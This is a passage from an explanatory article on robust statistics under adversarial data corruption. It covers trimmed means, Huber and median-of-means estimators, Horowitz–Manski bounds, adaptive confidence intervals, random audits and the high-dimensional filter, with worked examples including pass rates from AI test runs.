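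An analyst can't fully check these assumptions on the suspect data, because an adversary who replaces records can delete the readings that would refute them. Evidence for them has to come from elsewhere, such as older records the adversary could not reach or a hard limit in the system. If a service cuts off every request at 1,000 ms, replacing 5% of the readings moves their mean by at most 50 ms, whatever the shape of the distribution.

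### Trimmed means, Huber's estimator and median of means

The median ignores most of what the readings contain, and statisticians have several compromises between it and the mean. A trimmed mean sorts the readings, drops a fixed share from each end and averages the rest. Huber's M-estimator, from his 1964 paper, keeps every reading but caps its influence. It is the value t that solves

Σ ψ(xᵢ − t) = 0

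where ψ(u) equals u when u is between −c and c, and otherwise equals whichever of −c and c is nearer. A reading of 1,000,000 ms then counts as if it were only c above the estimate. With a very large c the result is the mean, and as c shrinks towards zero it approaches the median.

Median of means randomly divides the readings into equal blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One false reading can spoil only one block, so the method works as long as fewer than half the blocks contain one. De Juan and Mazuelas prove guarantees for large samples when the clean readings follow an unknown distribution with finite variance and there are more than 2 but at most 2.5 blocks per false reading. If 5% of the readings are false (ε = 5%), 2.5 blocks per false reading means 8 readings per block.

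The next table compares these methods, first on B and then on unmanipulated but skewed data. The skewed readings follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and a few are very long. Their true mean is also 200 ms. All the figures are calculated from the definitions, with c set to 1.345 standard deviations, a common choice.

| Estimator | Worst bias in B when 5% of readings are replaced | Typical sampling error in B with 1,000 honest readings | Result on a large honest sample of skewed data (true mean 200 ms) |
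|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Unlimited | 0.63 ms | 200 ms |
| Median | 2.5 ms | 0.79 ms | 139 ms |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 3.9 ms | 0.64 ms | 178 ms |
| Huber's M-estimator | 3.3 ms | 0.65 ms | 179 ms |
| Median of means, blocks of 8 | 9.1 ms | 0.79 ms | 192 ms |

The trimmed mean does worse than the median in B even though it removes every false reading. The adversary replaces the lowest 50 readings with very high ones. Trimming the top 50 removes all of these, but trimming the bottom 50 removes the 50 lowest genuine readings that are left. The remaining data are the genuine readings above the 10th percentile, which average 203.9 ms. Trimming a quarter from each end reduces the bias to 2.7 ms but raises the sampling error to 0.69 ms.

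The worst case for median of means is an adversary who knows the blocks and puts one false reading into each of 50 blocks with low averages, out of 125. This moves the median from the 50th percentile of the original block averages to the 90th. When the honest data are normal, using blocks only makes the estimate worse, and de Juan and Mazuelas prove that a block size chosen for the broad class of distributions leaves an error of order √ε · σ even on normal data. The trimmed mean needs no such tuning to the distribution.

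In the skewed data in the last column, the median is 61 ms below the mean even with no adversary present, and more readings won't close the gap. Response times are often skewed in this way, so an engineer who replaces the mean with the median as a precaution may introduce a larger error than the one they fear. The median of 139 ms is the right answer if they want to know what a typical user experiences, but it is much too low for working out the total waiting time the service causes.

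Averaging within blocks reduces the problem, because averages of several readings are less skewed than single readings. But in a larger block, a false reading corrupts an average that includes more genuine readings. In units of σ, the gap between the median and the mean of the block averages shrinks roughly as 1/m for blocks of size m, while the damage from false readings grows as ε√m. The two balance when m is about ε^(−2/3), which gives an error of order ε^(2/3). De Juan and Mazuelas prove that no choice of blocks can improve on this order across light-tailed distributions in general. The trimmed mean does better there, with an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) when the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. For symmetric distributions whose median is sharply defined, including some with heavy tails, median of means reaches the best possible order, ε.

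These rates leave out constants, which can matter more than the rates when ε is as large as 5%. The proofs also cover different ranges of ε. For data with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas list guarantees up to 13% for the trimmed mean, 40% for median of means, and 36% for Olivier Catoni's M-estimator, which is related to Huber's. The trimmed mean's 13% limit comes from one particular proof, so the method may still work above it.

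### Reporting a range instead of a number

The two-truths argument shows that no estimator, including these, can narrow the range for data set A, where counting put the honest pass rate between 55% and 65% at an ε of 5%. True pass rates of 55% and 65% are at a distance of 0.10, which is 2ε, so an adversary can make either one look like 60%.

Horowitz and Manski (1992) proved the general result in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. If the recorded share of some outcome is q and the adversary could choose which records to replace, the honest share lies between q − ε and q + ε. If the errors strike independently of the honest values, as in Huber contamination, it lies between (q − ε)/(1 − ε) and q/(1 − ε), which for A is the range of 57.9% to 63.2% given earlier. Both ranges are cut off at 0 and 1, and both are tight, meaning that every value in them is consistent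 with the records.

The 55–65% range applies to the pass rate of these particular runs. For the system's true pass rate, sampling error widens the range to about 52–68% with a 95% margin, or to 54.7–65.3% with 100,000 runs. If the required pass rate for release is at least 50%, the system meets it despite the possible tampering. If it is 58%, we can't tell from these records whether the system meets it, and any number of further records with the same ε wouldn't change that.

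The same limit applies when a judge sorts answers into several grades. According to *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019), the maximum-likelihood estimate, here the recorded share of answers in each grade, has the best possible order of error under every contamination model the paper considers.

Horowitz and Manski also bound percentiles without assuming anything about the shape of the clean distribution. When an adversary may have replaced 5% of the readings, the clean median lies between the 45th and 55th percentiles of the recorded data. If the readings in B form a perfect bell curve around 200 ms, this range is 197.5 to 202.5 ms. An analyst who can use a median instead of a mean therefore doesn't need to assume symmetry.

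Extreme percentiles are much more fragile. Operators often judge a service by its 99th percentile, the time that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. An adversary who can replace 5% of the readings can hide all of that slowest 1%, so the recorded data can't give an upper limit for the honest 99th percentile. If the adversary can only add readings, and these make up 5% of the recorded data, the honest slow readings are still there, so the honest 99th percentile must lie between the 94.05th and 99.05th percentiles of the recorded data.

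If all the honest readings are kept, the mean can also be bounded. Under Huber contamination with an ε of 5%, the honest mean is at least the average of the lowest 95% of the observed distribution and at most the average of the highest 95%. For the bell curve around 200 ms, this gives 197.8 to 202.2 ms, again with no assumption about shape. Horowitz and Manski explain why this is consistent with the claim that the mean has no robustness without such assumptions. That claim applies before the data arrive, when nothing limits how far false readings could move the mean. Once the analyst has the observed distribution, the range is finite as long as that distribution's mean is finite, although a few enormous readings will make the range very wide.

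Horowitz and Manski concluded that robust statistics had the wrong goal. In the published version, *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Manski and Horowitz, 1995), they argue that if the true value is not identifiable, it is more natural to estimate its bounds than to pick a single point. For A this is hard to dispute, since reporting only "60%" leaves out that the true value could be anywhere from 55% to 65%. But some decisions, such as ranking models, need a single number, and the middle of the range then has the smallest worst-case error.

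Examining the actual data can also allow a more accurate estimate than the worst-case guarantee. Suppose data set B contains 950 readings in a bell curve around 200 ms and 50 readings of 10,000 ms, and the adversary can only add records, up to 5% of the total. If honest readings are normal with a standard deviation of 20 ms, all 50 high readings must be false. The adversary has then reached the 5% limit, so the other 950 readings are honest and their average has only sampling error. The median of all 1,000 would still be 1.3 ms too high. This method doesn't work for data set A, because honest runs routinely produce every value that a false record can take.

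## What if the share of false records is unknown?

The margins of error given so far all depend on ε, the share of records that the adversary controls. An analyst seldom knows ε, and can't estimate it from the records if the false ones may follow any distribution. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, show this with a small example. Suppose that 10% of a system's recorded test runs are passes and the rest are failures. The true pass rate may be 10%, with every record honest (ε = 0). It may also be 0, if an adversary added false passes until they made up 10% of the records (ε = 10%). Either way, each record has a 10% chance of being a pass, independently of the others, so no calculation on the records can tell the two cases apart.

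A 95% confidence interval is valid if it contains the true value at least 95% of the time in every case the analyst considers possible. A valid interval here has to cover both 0% and 10%, so it is at least 10 percentage points wide no matter how many runs are collected.

False records can even follow the clean distribution exactly, in which case they leave no trace. Data that look perfectly honest are therefore compatible with a large ε, and no method can derive an upper limit on ε from the records alone. (A lower limit is sometimes possible if the analyst knows the clean distribution, since records that don't fit it must be false.)

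Researchers studying this problem usually let the analyst assume a cap on ε, such as 5% or one half. The analyst can then calculate the margin conservatively, as if ε equaled the cap. Until Luo and Gao studied the problem, it was an open question whether an interval could be valid for every ε up to the cap and still become shorter when the data were cleaner. Statisticians call such an interval adaptive, a use of the word unrelated to adaptive adversaries.

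### A good estimate without a short interval

Estimation doesn't require knowing ε, the share of false records. If few records are false, the median is accurate whether or not the analyst knows that. For pass rates, Cho and colleagues prove that an estimator that does not use ε can match the error of the best one that does, up to a constant factor.

An interval must also bound the error, and that bound depends on ε. In the 90/10 example, the natural estimate is 10%, which is exactly right if every record is honest and 10 points too high if the passes are false. The estimate may well be excellent, but the analyst cannot show that it is.

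### Pass rates near 0 or 1

If the adversary can only add records and every recorded run is a fail, the true pass rate must be close to 0. A system that sometimes passes would leave honest passes in the data, and this adversary can't remove them. Cho and colleagues show that if ε is below one half, the true pass rate lies between 0 and 4·ln(40)/n with at least 95% confidence. For 1,000 runs, the upper limit is 1.5%. A direct calculation tightens this to 0.6%, compared with 0.3% for an analyst who knows that every record is honest.

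For other pass rates, the analyst can use Horowitz and Manski's range for added records, with the cap in place of ε. With a cap of 5%, the true pass rate is at most the recorded share of passes divided by 0.95, and the true fail rate is at most the recorded share of fails divided by 0.95. With an allowance for sampling error, Cho and colleagues arrive at the interval

[1 − C·(share of fails + 1/n), C·(share of passes + 1/n)]

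where C is a constant that depends on the cap and the confidence level. The length of this interval is at most of order min(p, 1 − p) + 1/n + ε. It therefore gets shorter as ε falls, even though the formula does not contain ε.

The table gives the possible true pass rates when n is so large that sampling error no longer matters. The last column shows what changes if the adversary can also replace honest records of their choice.

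| Recorded share of passes | False records added, at most 5% of the total | False records added, just under 50% of the total | Up to 5% of records replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0–5% |
| 1% | 0–1.1% | 0–2% | 0–6% |
| 10% | 5.3–10.5% | 0–20% | 5–15% |
| 60% | 57.9–63.2% | 20–100% | 55–65% |
| 99% | 98.9–100% | 98–100% | 94–100% |

An adversary who can replace records can turn real passes into fails, which makes a report of no passes much weaker evidence that the system can't pass. This matters for tests of dangerous abilities, where a pass suggests the system has the ability and a developer would like to report none. If the developer could have edited 5% of the results, a report of no passes is compatible with a true pass rate of up to 5%.

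For data set A, where 60% of the records show a pass, the range is the same whether the adversary falsified 5% of the records or none.

### Several runs in each record

The 90/10 problem largely goes away if each record summarises many runs. Suppose 1,000 outside testers each run a system 100 times and report the number of passes. A dishonest tester can report any number, and ε is now the share of dishonest testers. If the true pass rate were 0 and 10% of the testers were dishonest, the other 90% would all report 0 passes. If the true pass rate were 10%, an honest tester would report 0 only about once in 38,000 times, so the two cases are now easy to tell apart.

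Cho and colleagues prove that if the cap is small and the pass rate is not close to 0 or 1, the best adaptive interval for m runs per record has a length of order

(1/√m) · (1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))) + 1/m

With m = 1, the last term keeps the interval long however large n is, as in the 90/10 example. With a large m, the interval can become short, but only slowly as n grows. A large m helps only if the tampering is confined to a minority of testers. If someone with access to a shared grading program flips a tenth of all the runs at random, nearly every tester's count is affected, so ε is close to 100%.

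The method also works for counts of events, such as errors per minute, if honest counts follow the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant rate. It fails for networks. In the model that Cho and colleagues study, any two honest members are linked with the same probability, and the adversary controls every link of a share ε of the members. The adversary can make the network look like an honest one with a slightly different link probability. As a result, no valid interval gets shorter by more than a constant factor when ε is below the cap. For an honest network of 1,000 members with a link probability of 50%, the best estimate of that probability has an error of order 0.0005, but the shortest valid interval has a length of order 0.016.

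### Normal data

For normal data with a known standard deviation σ, Luo and Gao found that adaptation is possible but expensive. If the analyst knows ε, the shortest valid interval has a length, in units of σ, of order

1/√n + ε

If the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the order is

1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

The second formula applies even when every record is honest, though its last term is then zero. Going from 1,000 to a million honest records reduces 1/√n from 0.032 to 0.001, but reduces 1/√(ln n) only from 0.38 to 0.27. These figures leave out constants, so the trend matters more than the values. A thousand times as much data makes the interval 32 times shorter for an analyst who knows the data are honest, but only 29% shorter for one who suspects they might not be.

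Data set B shows why more data help and why the benefit is small. Suppose the recorded response times form a perfect bell curve around 200 ms with a standard deviation of 20 ms, and the analyst wants to know whether the true mean could be 201 ms, with false readings making up 5% of the data and hiding the difference. If it were, a million readings would include about 24,300 honest ones above 240 ms, but the recorded curve has only 22,750 there. Since the adversary can add readings but not remove them, the analyst can rule out 201 ms. With 1,000 readings, the two numbers are 24 and 23, which are too close to tell apart. Smaller shifts show up only further out in the tail, where readings are so rare that the amount of data needed grows exponentially. This is the source of the logarithm.

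Luo and Gao's interval uses this kind of evidence at many points in the tail. Let Φ(t) be the share of a normal distribution that lies below t standard deviations above its mean. For each t, take the recorded value that a share 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the readings exceed, and call it q(t). Then, with high probability, the true mean is at most

q(t) − tσ + 2σ/t

An adversary who adds high readings raises this bound, which makes it less useful but leaves it valid. Adding low readings can't lower it enough to make it wrong, because at least 95% of the data are honest. The low readings give a lower bound in the same way. Luo and Gao calculate the bounds for every t from 1.6 up to a limit that increases with n, prove that they all hold together with 95% probability, and keep the tightest on each side. Bounds with a large t have a smaller margin, 2σ/t, but even a few false readings can loosen them. When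 ε is small, more of these bounds remain tight, so the interval is shorter, and the analyst doesn't need to know ε.

The constants in this formula are too large for it to be practical with a 5% cap. For a perfect bell curve around 200 ms, it gives a margin of 16 ms with 1,000 readings and 9 ms with a million. If the analyst uses the median and sets ε to the cap of 5%, the margins are the 4.8 ms and 2.6 ms given earlier. No log of realistic size would make the formula's margin smaller than the median's. A sharper formula could do better, since a million readings are enough to rule out 201 ms.

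Even the slow improvement with n depends on exact assumptions:

- **The tails must be light.** The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak than the normal and heavier tails. If honest readings follow it with a standard deviation of 20 ms, an adversary who adds 5% of the readings can make services with true means of 199.3 and 200.7 ms both look exactly like an honest service at 200 ms. An infinite supply of honest data would not separate them.
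- **The analyst must know σ exactly.** A service with a mean of 201 ms and a standard deviation of 19.5 ms has fewer extreme readings. With the right 5% of false readings added, its data match the bell curve around 200 ms perfectly.
- **The adversary must be unable to remove readings.** Otherwise they can delete the surplus above 240 ms.

Luo and Gao prove that in each of these cases, assuming the share of false records equals the cap is the best an analyst can do, up to a constant factor. This approach may be good enough if the cap is low, as the 0.7 ms shift in the Laplace example suggests.

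### Regression, many measurements and trusted instruments

In some problems, not knowing ε makes almost no difference. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate how much each extra word in a prompt adds to the response time. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (Xie, Gao and Lafferty, 2025) covers the case where an adversary can corrupt response times but must do so without regard to the prompts, whose lengths are recorded correctly. For each candidate slope, the method subtracts the predicted time from the recorded time. At the true slope, the remainders are unrelated to prompt length, however extreme the false records are, but at a wrong slope, the remainders from uncorrupted records rise or fall with length. The method limits the influence of very large remainders, then keeps every slope at which the apparent relationship with length is small enough to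 be due to chance.

The cutoff for "small enough" does not depend on ε, the share of false records, so the analyst doesn't need to know ε. The interval's length is of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), which is the best possible even when ε is known. If half the response times are false, the interval is about twice as long as it would be if none were false. But the method loses its guarantee if an adversary can choose which prompts to target, because the adversary can then create a false connection between prompt length and response time.

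When each record consists of several measurements, the cost of not knowing ε is as high as for one, and there is a computing problem as well. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, study records of k independent normal measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. The analyst wants a region that contains the whole list of k true means. The smallest valid region has a diameter of order

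1/√(log(n/k)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

For a million honest records of 100 measurements each, this is 0.33, compared with 0.01 if the analyst knows that ε is 0 (again leaving out constants). Constructing the region requires combining Luo and Gao's bounds along every direction, which takes time exponential in k.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that faster methods are unlikely to do as well. To reach a diameter of 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a number of records that grows like k raised to a multiple of m, so halving the diameter multiplies the exponent by four. Estimating the means is not comparably hard, because fast methods that don't use ε already achieve the best possible order of error.

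An analyst may also be able to rule out some kinds of tampering. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, divide data collection into sourcing and measurement. Unsuitable people may get into an online survey, for example, while trained staff still evaluate every response correctly. In their model the adversary can choose what gets measured, but every item then passes through the same normal measurement noise. The noise blurs the false values too, which limits how well they can imitate a shift in the honest ones. With σ known, the shortest adaptive interval has a length of order

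σ · (n^(−1/4) + √ε / √(max(1, log(e·n·ε²))))

If σ is unknown, no adaptive interval can be shorter than order σ · n^(−1/8).

The next table compares these results for a single mean when none of the records happen to be false. Lengths are in units of σ and omit constants, so only comparisons within a row are very informative.

| What the analyst knows or assumes | 1,000 records | 1,000,000 records |
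|---|---|---|
| ε is 0 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| ε unknown, adversary can't control the noise, σ known | 0.18 | 0.032 |
| ε unknown, adversary can't control the noise, σ unknown | at least 0.42 | at least 0.18 |
| ε unknown, added records can be anything, σ known | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| ε unknown, added records can be anything, σ unknown | does not shrink | does not shrink |

Wang and colleagues prove that any interval valid against arbitrary added records is longer than necessary when the measurements are trustworthy. The analyst therefore has to decide beforehand whether to trust the measurement step and use the shorter interval, which may miss the true value if that trust is misplaced.

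### What a random audit adds

The most direct remedy is to learn more about ε from outside the data, by checking a random sample of records against the truth. Suppose an auditor checks 300 records and finds none false. If 1% or more of all the records were false, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that ε is below 1%. If one of the 300 is false, the limit rises to about 1.6%. The number of clean checks needed is roughly 3 divided by the desired limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000. This number hardly depends on the size of the data set.

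For data set A, lowering the cap on replaced records from 5% to 1% narrows the range for the honest pass rate of the 1,000 runs from 55–65% to 59–61%. With 100,000 runs and the same 60% of recorded passes, the system's true pass rate would lie between about 58.7% and 61.3% after allowing for sampling error. The system would then meet the required rate of 58%, which it could not be shown to meet with a cap of 5%. The audit and the interval each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined confidence is at least 90%.

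In data set B, the same audit reduces the safe margin around the median from 4.8 ms to 2.7 ms. Luo and Gao show that for normal data with added false records, not knowing ε widens the margin by at most a constant factor once the cap on ε is about 1/√n or lower. For 1,000 readings that cap is 3.2%, and 300 clean checks are more than enough to establish it. For a million readings it is 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 clean checks.

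The calculation is valid only if the auditor draws the sample after the data are fixed. An adversary who knows in advance which records the auditor will check can falsify only the others, and one who can still edit the data after the sample is drawn can do the same. The developer under examination should not be able to choose or predict the sample.

The check must also be reliable. If it detects only half of false records, 300 clean results show only that ε is below 2%. An auditor can regrade a test run from a trustworthy transcript or compare a device reading with an independent meter, but comparing a record with another copy from the same compromised system proves nothing. Rerunning the test is less useful than regrading it, because a system that passes 60% of the time will often give a different result even if the original record was genuine. For votes between models, an auditor may have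 nothing to check the record against, since they can't easily establish which answer the voter really preferred. This kind of audit also can't detect missing records, because the remaining records may all be genuine even if a developer deleted the failed runs.

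## How are many measurements estimated at once?

Most of the examples so far have one number in each record, but real records often hold many. A device may report a hundred readings at once, and a judge may score an answer on a hundred criteria. If an analyst takes a separate median for each measurement, the small errors add up, and an adversary can spread a change so thinly that no single measurement looks wrong.

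Data set C, a third invented example, holds 100,000 records of k = 100 measurements each. In honest records, the measurements are independent and normally distributed, each with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst does not know the true means. An adversary has added false records, which make up 5% of the total (ε = 5%). The error of an estimate is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true lists of means (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

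### Why distance checks and simple medians fail

A record of 100 measurements can be treated as a point in 100-dimensional space. An honest record's squared distance from the true means is a sum of 100 squares that average 1 each, so its distance is close to √100, or 10. About 99% of honest records lie between 8.2 and 11.8 from the true means. An analyst can safely discard records at a distance of 50, but discarding those near 10 would remove most of the honest data.

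Suppose each of the 5,000 false records reads exactly 1 on every measurement. Each is at a distance of 10, like a typical honest record. No single reading stands out either, since about one honest reading in six is above 1. But the false records are all off in the same direction, so they raise the mean of every measurement by 0.05. The total error is 0.5, compared with a sampling error of only about 0.03. In general, false records that pass a distance check can move the mean by about ε√k, so with 10,000 measurements the error would be 5.

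| Estimate | Error this attack causes in data set C |
|---|---|
| Mean of all records | 0.50 |
| Mean after discarding records more than 12 from the centre | 0.50 |
| Median of each measurement | 0.66 |
| Geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to the records) | 0.53 |

Diakonikolas and Kane show that both kinds of median can be wrong by order ε√k however much data there is. The hundred medians are fine if the analyst only wants each measurement's mean separately, because each median is off by less than 0.07. But these errors add up when the measurements are combined. The sum of the hundred medians is off by 6.6, compared with 5 for the sum of the means.

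Tukey proposed a better median in 1975. The depth of a point is the smallest share of records that lie on one side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For normal data its error is of order ε, whatever the value of k. But computing it is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast method that works on every data set. The obvious approach has to check a number of directions that grows exponentially with k. Kamath writes that every method known before 2016 either took exponential time or had an error that grew as a power of k. He quotes Huber's 1997 complaint that recent proposals seemed unusable for regression on a 2,000 by 50 table.

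### The filter

Two groups solved the problem independently in 2016. Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath, Daniel Kane, Jerry Li, Ankur Moitra and Alistair Stewart found fast methods whose error does not depend on k. Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala found a fast method whose error grows only as √(log k), and proved this bound for the weaker Huber contamination.

Lai, Rao and Vempala's method first discards extreme records, which limits the total variance the adversary can have added. At least half of the directions must then have nearly the right variance, and the ordinary mean is accurate in those directions. The method keeps the mean for that half and repeats the process on the other half. For 100 measurements, this takes about seven rounds.

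The filter comes from the other group's work, and Diakonikolas and Kane call it the method of choice in practice. Here a "direction" means a weighted sum of the measurements in which the squared weights add up to 1. The filter works as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the records and their covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of measurements varies together.
2. Find the direction in which the records have the largest variance. This is the matrix's top eigenvector, which standard software finds quickly.
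3. If that variance is within the limit assumed for honest data, stop and report the mean.
4. Otherwise, remove the records that lie furthest from the mean in that direction, and return to step 1.

In data set C, each measurement has a variance of almost exactly 1, so checking them separately would find nothing. The false records only create a correlation of about 0.05 between every pair of measurements, but these correlations add up in the direction that gives all 100 measurements a weight of 1/10, where the variance is 5.7. In this direction, honest records have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while every false record is at 10. The overall mean is 0.5, so removing all records more than 5 away from it removes all 5,000 false records and, on average, less than one honest record. On the next pass, the largest variance is about 1.07. If the analyst has set the limit at 1.2, the filter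 stops, and only sampling error remains.

False records are often mixed in with honest ones. Step 4 will then remove some of both, but it only has to remove more false records than honest ones. If the honest data are normally distributed, the analyst can look for a cutoff beyond which there are far more records than that distribution would produce. Most records past that cutoff must be false.

If the analyst assumes only that the honest records have bounded variance, Diakonikolas and Kane's filter removes records at random, each with a probability proportional to its score. The score is the squared distance from the mean in the chosen direction for the most extreme ε share of records, and 0 for the rest. False records cause most of the excess variance, so they account for at least half of the total score, and each pass removes on average at least as many false records as honest ones.

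To show that this procedure doesn't gradually delete too much honest data, Diakonikolas and Kane count the honest records that are missing plus the false ones that remain. If the adversary replaced εn of the n records, the count starts at 2εn, and on average it never rises. With probability at least 2/3, it therefore never exceeds 6εn. Each pass deletes at least the record with the highest score, so the process must end. On real data with planted false records, a few passes are typically enough. The analyst can also reduce the weights of suspect records instead of deleting them, which removes the randomness but tends to be slower.

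### Why bounded variance keeps the mean close

The filter relies on a result that Bahng and Zhang call the fundamental lemma of robust mean estimation. It makes exact the earlier argument that bounded variance limits how far an adversary can move the mean. If two distributions of a single number are at a total variation distance of at most ε and both variances are at most σ², then

gap between the means ≤ 2σ · √(ε/(1 − ε))

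The proof pairs draws from the two distributions so that they differ with probability at most ε. Let D be the difference within a pair and g the average of D, which is the gap between the means. Since D is zero except with probability ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

g² ≤ ε · (average of D²)

The average of D² is the variance of D plus g². D has a standard deviation of at most σ + σ, so its variance is at most 4σ². This gives g² ≤ ε(4σ² + g²), which rearranges to the bound above.

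The constant in this bound can't be improved. For σ = 20 ms and a distance of 0.10, the bound is 13.3 ms, which is exactly the gap between the two services described earlier that had the same usual response time but rare readings on opposite sides of it.

The lemma applies to the honest sample and the records the filter keeps, because the two differ in only a small share of records and both have bounded variance in every direction. If their means were far apart, they would be far apart in some direction, which the lemma rules out. The bound does not contain k, so the error no longer grows with the number of measurements.

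### How much harm can pass the check?

When the analyst knows how much the honest records vary, a direct calculation gives a tighter bound. Diakonikolas and Kane split the variance in any direction into three parts:

variance = (1 − ε) · V_honest + ε · V_false + ε(1 − ε) · Δ²

V_honest and V_false are the variances within the honest and false records, and Δ is the distance between their averages. The false records move the overall mean by εΔ. As with a single measurement, moving the mean further requires a larger Δ, which increases the variance.

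In data set C, the adversary who put every false record at 10 moved the mean by 0.5 and raised the variance to 0.95 + 0.0475 × 100, or 5.7. To keep the variance below 1.2, an adversary must choose a Δ of at most 2.3, which moves the mean by only 0.11. Spreading the false records over several directions doesn't help, because their combined effect is still a shift in one direction, where the same limit applies.

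This limit assumes that the adversary can only add records. An adversary who can replace 5% of the records can move the mean by 0.26. Deleting honest records at the low end raises the mean and also reduces the honest variance, which leaves more room for false records at the high end. No method can rule out an error of 0.07 when records are added or 0.13 when they are replaced, so the filter's check allows about twice the unavoidable error in both cases.

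A data set can therefore pass the check and still contain false records. Data set C can pass with 5,000 false records that sit 2.3 standard deviations from the honest average in one direction. It can also pass if the false records are at a distance of 10 in random directions. Those records would be practically impossible to tell from honest ones, but they would largely cancel out and typically move the mean by less than 0.01. The check limits the error in the mean but not in other quantities estimated from the same records, such as how often a rare fault occurs.

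The analyst also can't set the limit arbitrarily low. Even in honest data, the largest variance over all directions is about (1 + √(k/n))², because there are so many directions that the variance looks large in some of them by chance. This is 1.06 for the 100,000 records in C, but it would be 1.73 for 1,000 records. With a limit of 1.75, an adversary who adds 5% of the records can move the mean by 0.2.

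### What must be known about the honest records?

The proofs for the filter require the honest sample to be *stable*, meaning that the mean and variance of the remaining records stay close to their true values in every direction, whichever ε share of the honest records someone deletes. If the tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's and the covariance is known, a sample of order k/ε² records is almost always stable. For C, that is 40,000 records, ignoring constants. If only the variance is bounded, about k/ε records are enough, but the guarantee is weaker.

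The table gives the order of the error under strong contamination, in units of the standard deviation of the honest data, for samples large enough that sampling error doesn't matter. "Fourth moments" are averages of the fourth power of the deviation from the mean. Bounding them in every direction limits extreme records more tightly than bounding the variance alone.

| Assumption about honest records | Best possible error | Error of the filter and similar fast methods | The latter at ε = 5% | The latter at ε = 0.1% |
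|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, covariance known | ε | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, covariance known | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | ε√(ln(1/ε)) | 0.09 | 0.003 |
| Fourth moments bounded, covariance known | ε^(3/4) | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.006 |
| Fourth moments bounded, covariance unknown | ε^(3/4) | √ε | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Variance bounded, nothing else known | √ε | √ε | 0.22 | 0.03 |

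The filter checks for excess variance, so the analyst needs to know the covariance of the honest data to tell how much variance is normal. If the honest variance in some direction is 0.2 but the analyst allows 1.2 in every direction, an adversary who adds 5% of the records can raise the variance to that limit and move the mean by 0.23 instead of 0.11.

The opposite mistake is to assume too little variance. Real measurements are often correlated, for example when heavy traffic slows every part of a service at once. If every pair of measurements in an honest version of C had a correlation of 0.05, the largest variance would be about 6, slightly more than under the attack, so failing the variance check does not prove tampering. An analyst who assumed independence would remove honest records from the busiest and quietest periods.

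According to *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation* (Oliveira, Rico and Thompson, 2026), even a rough estimate of the covariance helps. The paper studies methods that repeatedly adjust the records' weights and let the analyst supply an estimate of the honest records' covariance. An inaccurate estimate adds an error of order √(ετ), where τ measures how far the estimate is from the truth. If the estimate is within 10% of the true variance of 1 in every direction, τ is at most 0.2, and for ε = 5% the added error is of order 0.1, compared with 0.22 with no estimate. τ is zero if the estimate is off by the same amount in every direction, so an analyst who knows that the measurements are independent and equally variable doesn't need to know how variable they are.

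Oliveira and colleagues prove their guarantees only for ε somewhat below one third. Earlier work had shown that methods of this type can get stuck at a very bad answer once ε reaches one third, and Oliveira and colleagues found the same threshold in their own simulations. The theoretical limit for any method is one half.

Without trustworthy older records, an analyst can estimate the covariance from the suspect records themselves if the data are normally distributed, because the fourth moments of a normal distribution follow from its variances and covariances. Kamath describes a fast method that does this with about k² records, or 10,000 for k = 100.

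### What seems to be out of reach for fast methods

Bahng and Zhang state in their lecture notes that a fast method achieves an error of order ε for normal data under strong contamination. This conflicts with Diakonikolas and Kane and with Kamath, who give an error of order ε√(log(1/ε)) for fast methods in that setting. An error of order ε is possible there with unlimited computing time, and Diakonikolas and Kane cite a fast method that achieves it when the adversary can only add records. Bahng and Zhang seem to have mistakenly attributed this accuracy to fast methods under strong contamination.

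There is good evidence that no fast method can remove the extra factor. In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2016), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that any statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomial time to remove it. These algorithms work from approximate averages and include nearly all the standard techniques. Later work extended the result to two other broad classes of algorithms. These results don't cover every possible algorithm, but an analyst loses little by accepting the factor, which is 1.7 for ε = 5% and 2.6 for ε = 0.1%.

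Tampering can greatly increase the number of records a fast method needs, according to the same paper. Estimating the covariance of k normally distributed measurements to within 10% takes about k records if none are false. If a small share are false, about k records are still enough given unlimited computing time, but fast statistical query algorithms need about k². For 10,000 measurements, that is 100 million records instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors. A similar gap appears when the analyst tries to save data by using the fact that only a few of the means differ from zero.

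Such a gap can arise without false records. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) considers an adversary who can only hide honest records. The probability of hiding a record may depend on its values but is at most ε. To detect a shift of size δ in the mean, a fast statistical query algorithm needs a number of records that grows as k raised to a power of order (ln(1/(1 − ε))/δ)², so halving δ roughly quadruples the exponent.

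When the covariance is unknown, fast methods lose more than a logarithmic factor in accuracy. With bounded fourth moments, an error of order ε^(3/4) is possible in principle, but fast methods reach only √ε. To do better, they would have to check that the fourth moments are small in every direction. The direction with the largest variance is easy to find, but no fast method is known for finding the one with the largest fourth moment, even approximately.

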